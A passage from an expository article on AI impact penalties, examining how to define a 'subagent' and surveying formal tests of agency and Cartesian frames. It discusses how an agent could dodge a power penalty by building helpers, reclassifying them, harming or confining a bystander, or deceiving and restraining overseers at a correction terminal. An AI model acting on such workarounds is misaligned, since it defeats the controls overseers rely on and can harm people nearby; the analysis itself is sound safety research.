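| Corporation the agent founded | Yes | While it gives the orders | On paper | Yes |
| Scattered pieces of code | Yes | Not necessarily | No single piece does | Only together, if at all |
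| Employee | No | In working hours | Usually not | Yes |
| Meme | Perhaps the first version | No | No | No |
| Rocks with water running through them | It arranged them | Not once the water runs | No | No |
| Boulder rolling past the button | No, though it may have pushed it | No | No | No |
| The agent's owner | No | No | Yes, if all goes well | Yes |

Combining the criteria doesn't solve the problem. If a subagent must meet all four, only the corporation comes close to qualifying, and the agent could disqualify it by no longer giving it orders. If one criterion is enough, both the owner and the bread qualify. Counting how many criteria each case meets is no better, because the owner would score higher than the rocks.

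In two of the cases, it is also unclear where the subagent begins and ends. Each fragment of the scattered code may do little by itself, so a test applied to one object at a time would miss them all. The meme exists only in the heads of people who also do many other things. If the agent has persuaded a thousand people to repeat a slogan, it seems wrong to count everything those people could achieve, and also wrong to count nothing.

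### Too narrow and too wide

A definition that is too narrow fails to count some power, such as the second robot's in the button example. A broader definition would guard against this error but would sometimes penalize the agent for a bystander, a trade-off that might seem prudent.

That isn't prudent, because some of the bystanders are people. Suppose crates block a woman's short route to the red button, leaving her five moves away, and the first robot's task is to clear them. Once it has, she is one move from the button. The robot stays eight moves from the button throughout, so its own excess power is zero. If the definition counts her as a subagent and her policy may vary in both the present state and the inaction baseline, the pair's attainable utility is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 in the baseline and 0.9 once the crates are gone. The robot therefore incurs a penalty on gains of 0.310 on every later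 turn for helping her.

The robot can avoid this by leaving the crates where they are. If it needs the reward for clearing them, it can clear them and then lock her out of the room. The incentive is even worse when the baseline is the starting state, because the robot incurs the same 0.310 penalty if it does nothing and she finds a shortcut by herself. Its best way to remove that penalty may be to put her back where she was.

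Turner noticed early on that some approaches to limiting impact also unintentionally apply to things humans do. His example was whitelisting, which permits only the kinds of change on an approved list. He also imagined an agent taking precautions across the whole region of space it could affect, because other agents' actions might lead to side effects.

A definition that counts too many systems as subagents can also hide a gain in the agent's own power. If the woman is one move from the button in both the present state and the baseline, and the robot walks from eight moves away to two, the robot's own attainable utility rises from 0.430 to 0.810. The uncorrected penalty, which covers only the robot, would record this gain of 0.380. A penalty that also counts the woman as a subagent would miss it, because the joint attainable utility is 0.9 before and after, since she could always have reached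 the button first.

Counting people does harm in the part of the penalty that falls on gains, but it might do some good in the part that falls on losses. Suppose instead that her short way is clear in the baseline, so the joint figure there is 0.9. If the robot piled crates across it, the figure would drop to 0.590, and the robot would be penalized 0.310 for getting in her way. But Armstrong proved that a penalty on losses extends to the pair without a definition of subagent, so the definition is needed mainly for gains, where counting people does harm.

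A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 work raised the same problem by asking what would happen if designers removed the comparison with doing nothing from attainable utility preservation. The agent would then have a reason to keep its attainable utility low in absolute terms, and the commenter expected it to stop any nearby human from becoming too good at achieving the auxiliary reward. The commenter attributed this to the penalty's failure to distinguish humans from subagents.

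Turner replied that the change would lead the agent to stop people from actually producing the reward, at least if the agent can observe the whole state of the world. The button example supports this. If the woman is about to press the button, the robot only has to wait, so its attainable utility is 0.9 and it could lower this by stopping her. If she is going to walk past, its attainable utility is 0.430 however able she is, so the robot gains nothing by making her less able. Turner thought the commenter's change was a fairly decent idea for an agent that observes only part of the world.

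Turner's correction holds for the penalty under discussion, in which only the agent's policy varies. It doesn't hold for the joint penalty Armstrong wanted, in which the woman's policy varies too. The figure is then 0.9 whether or not she intends to press anything, because her ability alone raises it. Turner could rule out an incentive to keep people weak in the commenter's version, but that incentive returns if designers adopt the better counterfactual with a definition of subagent that includes her.

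### Alice, Bob and Carl

The same commenter gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son, Carl, walks around and breaks a vase. The commenter wrote that who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age, and that societies have developed complicated rules to settle such questions.

Carl is a good test of the everyday criteria because his parents meet several of them. They made him, shaped what he wants, and control much of what he does while he is small. Yet nobody would add the abilities of a forty-year-old Carl to those of his parents. If he was ever something like their subagent, he stopped being one gradually. A definition that classifies systems only once, when they are created, would therefore be wrong about Carl either in childhood or in adulthood.

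This led the commenter to expect that robust penalties in complex worlds would need specific knowledge of those worlds, even though simple penalties that encode nothing about their surroundings had worked surprisingly well in simple test worlds. Turner disagreed. He thought there was already evidence that simple measures scale to complex environments, and he called responsibility "a red herring in impact measurement".

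Turner is right about responsibility in one sense, because the formula for joint excess power contains no term for blame. We could agree that Alice and Bob did everything good parents should, and still want to know what the three of them could do together. In *Artificial agents*, the philosophers Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) make a similar complaint about the wider debate on machines and morals. They argue that two decades of discussion about a "responsibility gap" rest on an incoherent concept and distract from more important gaps in control.

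But the parable raises the same problem without the word. Someone still has to decide whether Carl's policy varies in the calculation, and his age still seems to matter. Turner answered that a good penalty shouldn't need to account for other agents' power directly, since the minimal design only has to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

He explained why in the separate discussion mentioned above, where he said an impact measure could serve two purposes: stopping an AI from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, and discouraging unwanted side effects, such as running over ten cats to avoid two pigeons. He granted that discouraging side effects would eventually require *semantic structure*, meaning information about what particular things are and how much people care about them. He thought that stopping catastrophic power-seeking would not require it, if that problem has a clean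 solution. The corrigibility researcher was less sure, and thought that the desire for power becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals meet, and that a theory of power therefore needs a model with at least two players.

Armstrong's result counts against Turner here because the penalty fails on gains, the part meant to stop power-seeking. If repairing it requires telling a helper from a bystander, then preventing power-seeking depends on the kind of distinction Turner hoped would matter only for cats and pigeons. He could still be right if somebody defines the robot's own power well enough that the distinction follows from the definition.

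Ideas of responsibility also tend to enter the discussion. In another exchange, somebody asked whether the idea of a low-impact AI fails if people use the results of its experiments to build a high-impact one. The reply was that it doesn't, because the low-impact AI would have done nothing bad to us and building the other would be "on us". That sounds reasonable, but it depends on treating the builders as people with their own goals, even though the AI's results made their project possible. A definition of subagent would have to support that judgment.

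### Why an approximate definition is not enough

Most of our concepts have imprecise boundaries, and we can still use them. A dictionary may define "chair" in a way that excludes beanbags, but this does no harm because the exclusion doesn't lead people to make more beanbags.

People can respond to a legal definition by arranging to fall outside it. If the law gives employees rights that it denies to contractors, some firms will rewrite their contracts to turn employees into contractors who do the same work. This doesn't require bad intent, because anyone who picks the cheaper of two arrangements will tend to choose whatever the definition leaves out.

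A definition inside an agent's objective is in the second position, with a more thorough reader. Suppose two plans do equally well at the task and differ only in a feature that the definition mentions. In one plan the second robot counts as a subagent and in the other it doesn't. The agent has a reason to prefer the other whenever

c < λ · p

where c is the cost of changing the feature, p is the penalty that the change would avoid, and λ is the weight on the penalty. In the button example p is 0.470 a turn. With λ = 0.67 and no scaling, that is 0.315 of reward a turn. Under the inaction baseline it recurs for as long as the situation lasts, and at γ = 0.9 an endless run of such charges is worth ten times as much, or 3.15. An agent whose whole task earns a reward of 1 would therefore go to a good deal of trouble to have its helper classified differently.

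The inequality is part of ordinary planning, and the agent would apply it to the length of a corridor in the same way, so none of this requires the agent to want to deceive anyone. Turner's early list of requirements for impact measures included not allowing easy workarounds. He later stopped grading proposals that way, but the requirement is hard to do without here.

How much a flaw in the definition matters depends on how capable the agent is. A participant in a debate about impact measures argued that a misaligned AI far more intelligent than people is in effect searching for gaps in every precaution, and will find whichever bad outcome the designers failed to exclude. If so, a definition with one easily exploited exception offers very little protection. A rough definition could be good enough for a floor-sweeping robot that considers a few dozen plans, because the robot may never come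 across the exception.

Designers might also hope to repair the definition as they go. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a safety layer with a special input terminal, through which people can close loopholes they discover in an agent's goals and constraints, or switch the agent off. The agent may acquire an incentive to interfere, for instance by deceiving or restraining the people at the terminal, and Holtman designs the layer with this in mind. But correcting the first robot's objective does nothing to a second robot that no longer takes orders from it, so a repair would help with the next subagent but would not remove the one that revealed the mistake.

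Another participant in the discussion with Turner thought that an agent might learn the semantic structure it needs by observing how people have arranged the world, without anyone writing it down. A learned concept of "subagent" would probably handle the employee and the meme more sensibly than any of the four criteria. But it would be subject to the same inequality, and it might do worse on unfamiliar systems, since the agent would have learned it from arrangements people had already made.

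### Six conditions

The following conditions are this reference's own summary of what the cases require. No author cited here has proposed them as a list.

1. A definition should count systems with fixed programming. The second robot in the button example plans nothing and never changes course, and it is still the standard case of uncounted power.

2. It should leave out ordinary causes. Wind, conveyor belts and falling vases all carry the effects of an agent's actions forward, and they already appear in the transition rule. If each of them became a subagent with abilities to be added in, an agent could hardly open a window without a penalty, and a penalty that prevents all useful work is no use to anyone.

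3. It should leave out people who are pursuing their own ends, including people whom the agent has helped or taught. The employee is the awkward case. What he does on the agent's instructions looks like the agent's doing and the rest of his life does not, so the definition may have to apply to part of what a person could do without applying to the person.

4. It should not rest on features that are cheap to change. By the inequality above, "cheap" means costing less than the penalty saved. Job titles, ownership papers and a place on a list of launched processes all fail this test, and present control fails it as well, since an agent can give up control by doing nothing more than ceasing to listen.

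5. It should come with a set of alternative policies for each system that it counts. For a robot we might think of every program that its hardware could run, but a boulder has no obvious equivalent.

6. The agent should be able to compute it, from what it knows and while it is deciding what to do. This is a severe demand. A robot with five possible actions on each turn has 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences of actions over eight turns, and two such robots have about 153 billion between them. That is after somebody has said which object is the second robot. If any combination of twenty objects on the floor might be the subagent, as the scattered code suggests, there are more than a million combinations to consider first.

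The last condition would be easier to meet if people, rather than the agent, did the measuring. The corrigibility researcher found that defining control mathematically required additions to the model that the agent's own reward function didn't need, and suggested that studying power among several players might require them too. Such a definition could help people inspect a system from outside, but it couldn't serve as a term in the penalty, because the agent has to evaluate the penalty for actions it hasn't yet taken.

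The first two conditions are the hardest to satisfy together. The agent's attainable utility depends on the second system only through the response function σ, and σ is the same for a robot programmed to go straight past the button as for a boulder rolling along the same path at the same speed. A definition based only on σ therefore cannot count the robot and exclude the boulder. A definition that does both needs some further fact, such as how the system came to have its course or how it would behave in different surroundings. Formal tests of agency are meant to identify facts of this kind.

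## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

The obvious difference between the programmed robot and the boulder is that the robot is an agent. Every subagent is presumably an agent, so a reliable test of agency would at least rule out some of the objects on the floor as subagents.

Most of the formal tests start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in describing something as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it does. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. In the *physical stance*, we instead predict from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of.

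### Comparing two explanations of the same behavior

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the choice between the stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs, then compares two families of explanation. In a *device* explanation, the outputs follow from the inputs by a rule, while in an *agent* explanation they follow from the pursuit of a goal.

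They take three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is the opposite case. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well, even though the network only reacts to the current board position. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room close to the setting".

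Let x stand for the inputs and y for the outputs. M_d(y | x) is the probability that the device explanations give to those outputs, as a weighted average over all the devices on the observer's list. M_g(y | x) is the same kind of average over agents, with one agent for each goal on a second list. If the observer starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / ( M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x) )

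The agents can be imperfect. Each takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and the calculation averages over values of ε from 0 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid world in which a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. Each agent on the list has one of the balloons as its goal. A device's move depends only on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different devices. The numbers below are minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

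| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

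The odds are more than 900 to 1 that the triangle that went straight to a balloon is an agent. The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only if the list of possible agents includes some that occasionally switch goals. Without them, the agent explanation's score rises from 30.3 to 92.1 (lower is better), and the device explanation wins. A simple reactive rule predicts the wall-follower's path far better than any of the four goals, even though the wall-follower may seem to want to avoid walls.

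The test uses only behavior and the two lists, so the boulder and the fixed robot must get the same score if they move alike. Suppose the second robot rolls eight tiles in a straight line, passing right beside the red button halfway, and the only goal on the list is to touch the button. By the formulas from the grid world, this path has a probability of 0.0061 under the device explanations and about 0.000004 under the agent explanation. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.0007. If the tile where the path ends is added to the list as a second goal with equal weight, that probability rises to 0.90, because the path is the shortest way to that tile.

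The boulder makes the same jump, so the result depends heavily on which goals the observer thought of. If the observer lists enough destinations, most things that travel in straight lines will count as agents.

Orseau and colleagues wouldn't regard this as a refutation. They call their definition relative in the paper's subtitle, and they describe the probability as subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. The result depends on how the observer weights the possible devices and goals, as well as on which ones are listed. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them contain a complete planner, so the agent explanation's advantage over the device explanation can never exceed the penalty for describing that planner. If the observer penalizes programs that take long to run, the error goes the other way, and nearly everything may look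 like an agent, because the agents' planning isn't penalized. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. That may work, but an observer who wanted a different answer could choose a different penalty.

These tests also assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. This is easy for a robot, but with Armstrong's scattered pieces of code the tests would fail at this step, before the calculation began.

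### Adapting to a changed world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this kind of test considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, it stops the water as well as anything designed to do so, and an observer could mistake it for something that wants the water to stop. A longer record that included pipes of several widths would reveal the mistake, but an observer who collects one is already experimenting on the rock's surroundings.

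Their own definition relies on such experiments. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, and D is its choice. The floor is icy, so its final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is a chain in which D affects X and X affects U.

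Kenton and colleagues then pair each of these variables with a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the original variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, that of U is the cheese probability q, and that of D is the mouse's decision rule, or policy. An experimenter can change X by moving the mouse to another square in one round, or change the mechanism of X by replacing the ice for every round, which gives the mouse time to notice and learn.

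The discovery procedure begins by holding everything fixed except two variables, changing one of them and watching the other. If the other responds, the experimenter draws an arrow. For the mouse's policy, the relevant experiments come out like this:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
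| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A change in either the ice or the cheese can reverse the best choice, so both mechanisms get an arrow to the mouse's policy.

Next the experimenter looks for things the mouse cares about for their own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The matching experiment removes the cheese's effects on other variables, but there are none, so the mouse still responds to the cheese probability. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice stops affecting its position, since the choice then makes no difference. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow with these two properties *terminal*. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and a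 variable whose mechanism sends one is a utility. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, which identifies the mouse as an agent without assuming beforehand that it is one.

*Discovering Agents* proves that the procedure recovers the right graph under five assumptions. Two demanding ones are that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can reset each mechanism at will. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, a later version of the abstract, Kenton states explicitly that the procedure works from a given set of variables.

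The boulder fails this test because it rolls the same way whatever the button does. A thermostat also fails. If somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy of a trained reinforcement learning system usually fails too, because the policy is frozen after training.

The second robot in the button example also fails, which puts it in the same class as the boulder. This is a serious problem for an impact penalty, because a definition of subagent has to count systems with fixed programming. But the result applies more to a fixed course than to a fixed program. A robot that plans its route from a map would take another route if given a corrected map, even though its program never changes.

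### Whether the test counts the maker

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat, together with the process that created it, does adapt, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. A trained policy likewise becomes part of an agent once we include its training. They consider this an important insight because much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from whatever made it. They also think that the notion of agency needed to detect goal-directed behavior often includes the creation process.

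Whether a variable is included depends on the person drawing the graph. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, with one variable for the blueprint, one for the finished thermometer and one for whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and without correctness, it becomes the utility, as though the designer had wanted a thermometer for its own sake. They find none of these descriptions unreasonable.

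We can do the same with the second robot. Suppose the first robot wrote the second robot's program, and the second robot's errand is to carry a parcel to a shelf. An experimenter moves the shelf.

| Variables in the graph | When the experimenter moves the shelf | What comes out as the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Course and parcel | After the first robot has written the program | Nothing |
| Course and parcel | Before, with the first robot's knowledge | The second robot's course |
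| Program, course and parcel | Before, with the first robot's knowledge | The program |

The physical robot is the same in all three rows. In the middle row, it seems natural to credit the second robot with a decision. In the last row, the first robot makes the decision, and the second robot's course only transmits it, as the ice does for the mouse. A designer who wanted the second robot to count as an agent would have to choose the middle row, and Kenton and colleagues give no rule for preferring it.

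Including the maker distinguishes some cases that σ alone can't. A robot that somebody programmed and a boulder that the rain loosened can follow the same path, but only the robot's path would have been different if the shelf had been elsewhere. However, the distinction is between things that somebody aimed and things that nobody aimed, and a boulder can be aimed too. If the first robot pushed the boulder to flatten a fence, it would have pushed it differently on a different slope. The boulder and the robot that pushed it then pass the test just as the programmed robot and its programmer do.

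A designer might welcome that, since Armstrong thought a boulder could serve the first robot just as well. But the problem of ordinary causes returns. Bread and its baker also pass the test, because the baker would have used less yeast in a warmer kitchen, and so does every window that somebody opened to let in air.

Another difficulty comes from what impact penalties measure. The second robot's maker cares about the shelf, not the button. If an experimenter changes only what happens when something touches the button, the maker writes the same program as before. A test on a graph that contains just the robot's course and the button therefore finds no agent, even when the maker is included. The penalty's designer knows about the button because the auxiliary reward is about it, but knowing about the shelf is harder because it requires already understanding what the second robot is for.

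Nobody can run the experiment on a robot that already exists, either. Someone has to work out what the robot's maker would have done, and if the first robot bought the second from a factory, the makers are engineers neither robot has ever encountered.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include two people who worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticizes the earlier paper because nobody had defined what makes a variable a mechanism. The procedure finds no agent if we describe the position of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse can see, but it finds one if we rewrite the same facts as mechanisms.

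Their alternative does not use mechanism variables and returns to Dennett's idea of useful prediction. It also gives a number, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), instead of a yes or no. Entropy is a measure of randomness.

The calculation starts from a guess about what the system wants, in the form of a utility function U. For every average level of utility that some policy could reach, it finds the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. Such a policy embodies the assumption that the system achieves this much of its goal, and nothing else about it. The calculation then takes whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual behavior and compares its predictions with blind guessing:

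MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ ln π′(D | s) − ln(1/n) ]

Here π is the system's real policy and D is the action it takes after observing s. The system has n actions to choose from, and π′ ranges over the most random policies. If the system makes several decisions, the formula adds up their contributions.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is that the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The expected log probability of its move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing at random between the two directions. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum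 for a single choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely it is that a system's success or failure is an accident, and consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that rescaling the utility function does not change the score, and that a system scores zero for anything it cannot influence.

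If we don't know a system's utility function, we can take its highest score over a family of utility functions. Experiments in a windy grid world with a cliff used a small neural network to search for that function. A policy that moved randomly 10% of the time scored 26.1, one that did so 50% of the time scored 2.9, and one that did so 90% of the time scored 0.09. In another experiment, enlarging the goal from one square to three lowered the score for the known reward from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching the goal by chance became easier. The score for an unknown reward fell only from 34.3 to 33.6, because the policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were the only goals.

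Suppose a room is equally likely to start too cold or too warm, and U depends on whether the room ends up near the thermostat's setting. A working thermostat always chooses correctly between heating and not heating, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat stuck on "heat" is right only half the time and scores zero. But if U may depend on the temperature itself, the broken thermostat also scores 0.69, because it does exactly what an agent that prefers heat would do.

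The robot beside the button has five options, one of which touches the button. If it always turned aside to touch the button, its MEG with respect to the button would be ln 5 = 1.61. But it always goes straight on. The most random policy that never touches the button chooses evenly among the other four options, so the robot's MEG is ln(1/4) − ln(1/5) = 0.22.

The boulder's score depends on which options we assume it had. If we give it the robot's five options, it also scores 0.22. If we assume its momentum leaves it only one option, both logarithms are ln 1 and it scores zero. So MEG can distinguish the robot from the boulder only after someone specifies a set of alternative policies for each, which the joint penalty needs anyway.

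MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little. A low score need not mean that a system lacks goals, because the chosen variables may leave out what it was pursuing. They therefore recommend treating MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides. Computing MEG also requires running various policies in the environment, which may be impractical unless the environment is small.

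MEG is also a poor match for an impact penalty because it measures how a system uses its abilities, whereas joint excess power is about the abilities themselves. A machine that wanders at random half the time scores far lower on MEG than one that doesn't, although the two might be able to do exactly the same things under a different policy.

### Agency relative to a frame

Each of these tests gives an answer only after somebody makes a choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no test can avoid this, because we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments, much as we can state a car's speed only relative to something we treat as standing still.

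"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from four conditions for agency, drawn largely from earlier work in philosophy and biology: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that we can't decide whether a system meets any of these conditions without a commitment from outside the system.

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice affects some important quantities, including which policy is best.

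One condition concerns where a system's action starts. A bird's wingbeat starts in the bird, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we'd normally say that the wall's fall started outside the wall. This condition relies on work by Kenton and colleagues, who accept that the answer depends on which variables the causal graph contains.

Any behavior is consistent with some goal, since a reward function that is zero everywhere fits all behavior. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° may have the goal of doing so, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule out silly goals, we need an additional principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

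Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on which changes we count. Its actions vary with its inputs, but the function that maps inputs to actions stays the same.

Once we have chosen a boundary, agency means meeting all of the last three conditions. Each condition depends on an outside commitment, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency does too.

This is why the second robot got two different results from the adaptation test. Its programmer set its course, so the source of that course is outside the system if we draw the boundary around the robot alone, and inside if we include the programmer. We can draw the boundary either way for a thermostat and its designer, or a boulder and the person who pushed it.

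The argument doesn't fully support its conclusion, for two reasons. First, Abel and colleagues show that each condition requires some commitment, then call the choice of commitment arbitrary, which doesn't follow because some boundaries are much more useful than others. They leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but mention predictive power as a candidate, which would bring back Dennett's original standard. Second, the step from the individual conditions to agency needs more support. A rock might have a goal in one frame and adapt in another without meeting every condition at once in any sensible frame. Its lack of agency would then not depend on which sensible frame we chose. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof.

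They don't seem to have drawn a direct reply in print, but Kenton had earlier touched on the issue in an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*. He expected that some agency would remain if modelers merged detailed variables into coarser ones, but said he had no results to show it. Merging can still change the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues analyzed a learning system with an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that rates them, and found two agents in the detailed graph but only one in a coarser graph. This would affect a penalty that depends on which abilities are added together.

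Later papers disagree about how much the observer should matter. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds that goal-directedness depends on the observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticizes tests that model agents from outside, including that of Kenton and colleagues, for relying on the observer, because the results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) looks for a measure in a system's internal flow of information. It offers this only as a necessary condition, so the measure could rule out a candidate but couldn't establish that one is an agent.

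*Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes using the observer's own nature as the frame. A trained reinforcement learning agent treats part of its environment as another agent if it can predict that part from variations on its own dynamics. This suits an impact penalty in one respect, because the agent can detect other agents itself, by observation alone. So far the method has distinguished simple purposeful activity from random motion. The boulder is a harder case because its path is not random.

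A designer might be able to deal with the dependence on a frame by choosing one, writing it into the penalty and forbidding the agent to change it. The choice would be partly arbitrary, but so is the choice of auxiliary rewards, and penalties work with those anyway. But the frame has to include variables for whatever the agent might later set up, and the designer would have to choose them before knowing whether that will be a robot, a company or a slogan. If the agent chooses the variables instead, it can pick the frame in which it has no subagents.

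### Whose subagent

Even a perfect test of agency would not show which agents are subagents. In the tiled-floor example, it would pick out the second robot, the woman whose path the crates had blocked, and a neighbor's cleaning machine. Of these three, only the second robot's abilities should be included in the joint maximum.

The formula of Orseau and colleagues includes only one system's inputs and outputs, and MEG includes only one system's policy, so neither represents the first robot. The graphs of Kenton and colleagues are more suitable because they can include several agents at once, but the procedure distinguishes agents by the utilities they pursue. When a human and a robot assistant share a utility, which violates one of the five assumptions, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It therefore fails in the same cases as the everyday criterion of a shared goal.

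*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) groups the work of Kenton and colleagues with definitions of individual agency, then examines when several agents form a collective agent. That might help with the scattered pieces of code, but a subagent's relation to the agent it serves under is different from a collective's relation to its members.

A perfect test for agency might remove things that should stay on the list. It would presumably reject the boulder, but if Armstrong was right that a boulder can serve the first robot as well as a machine can, some subagents are not agents.

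Suppose a robot and a woman each send out another robot. The two robots they send are the same model, run the same program, and stand side by side, each one move from a button. Any test of agency would give these two the same score, but only the one sent by the robot is that robot's subagent.

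## Formal accounts of one agent being a subagent of another

A definition that tells those two robots apart has to mention the sender as well as the robot. The most developed mathematics for such relations is the theory of *Cartesian frames*, which the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant set out in online posts in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) later presented part of it to philosophers. The theory describes what agents could do, rather than what they want or actually do, so it suits joint excess power.

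### Agents as tables

A Cartesian frame is a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way its environment could be, and the entry where they meet is the world that results. In symbols, a frame is

C = (X, E, ·)

where X is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible environments, and x · e is the world that follows from option x in environment e. The theory assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. "Cartesian" refers to the strict separation between agent and environment within any one table.

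Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing a road without knowing the weather. In this example, each entry is a number for how much she likes an outcome, but it could also be a full description of what happens.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rows with identical entries count as one option, because choosing between them makes no difference. The same goes for columns. Two tables that match once we delete the duplicates represent the same situation, and we write this relation as ≃.

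### Commitments and teams

Garrabrant's post *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* uses "subagent" for two relations that don't look much alike. A football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has promised not to do something is a subagent of the same person before the promise. Garrabrant argues that we should think of these as one concept, partly because one short definition covers both.

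In words, C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose outcome is what D's agent does. In symbols, C ◁ D if there is a table Z, with C's options as its rows and D's options as its entries, such that

C ≃ D°(Z)

Each entry of Z is an option in D, and the table D°(Z) lists the world each option leads to. For the footballer, the columns of Z are the things his teammates might do, and each entry is a move by the whole team. The columns of D°(Z) cover both his teammates and everything outside the team, such as the opposing side and the referee.

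The promise is an *additive* subagent, which has the same columns as the original agent but fewer rows:

C ≃ (X, E) and D ≃ (Y, E), with X a subset of Y

*Committing* means deleting rows from the table. If the driver promises not to take the country road, her table loses its last row, and she becomes an additive subagent of her earlier self.

The footballer is a *multiplicative* subagent. Each of the team's options is a pair, made up of what he does and what the others do, and his own table treats the others' part as environment:

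C ≃ (X, Y × E) and D ≃ (X × Y, E)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent combines these two relations, because it is a member of a team that is itself the larger agent after a commitment. For example, if a company promises never to trade on Sundays, its sales department is a subagent of the company as it was before the promise. Either step can be trivial, so the theorem also covers subagents that involve only a commitment or only team membership.

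Commitments matter to an impact penalty because an agent can restrict its own future actions, but a second robot is a matter of teams.

### Moving the second robot across the table

In the button example, the two robots, A and S, can be treated as a single agent. Each robot has two choices, so the combined agent has four options.

*Externalizing* moves part of an agent's choice into its environment. To externalize S, we sort the pair's four options into two groups according to what A does. A keeps the choice between the groups. The environment gets a rule that picks one option from each group, which means a rule for what S does if A walks and what S does if A stays. That is exactly a response function σ. With two choices for each robot there are four such rules, so A's table looks like this:

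| | S always passes | S always turns aside | S turns aside only if A walks | S turns aside only if A stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
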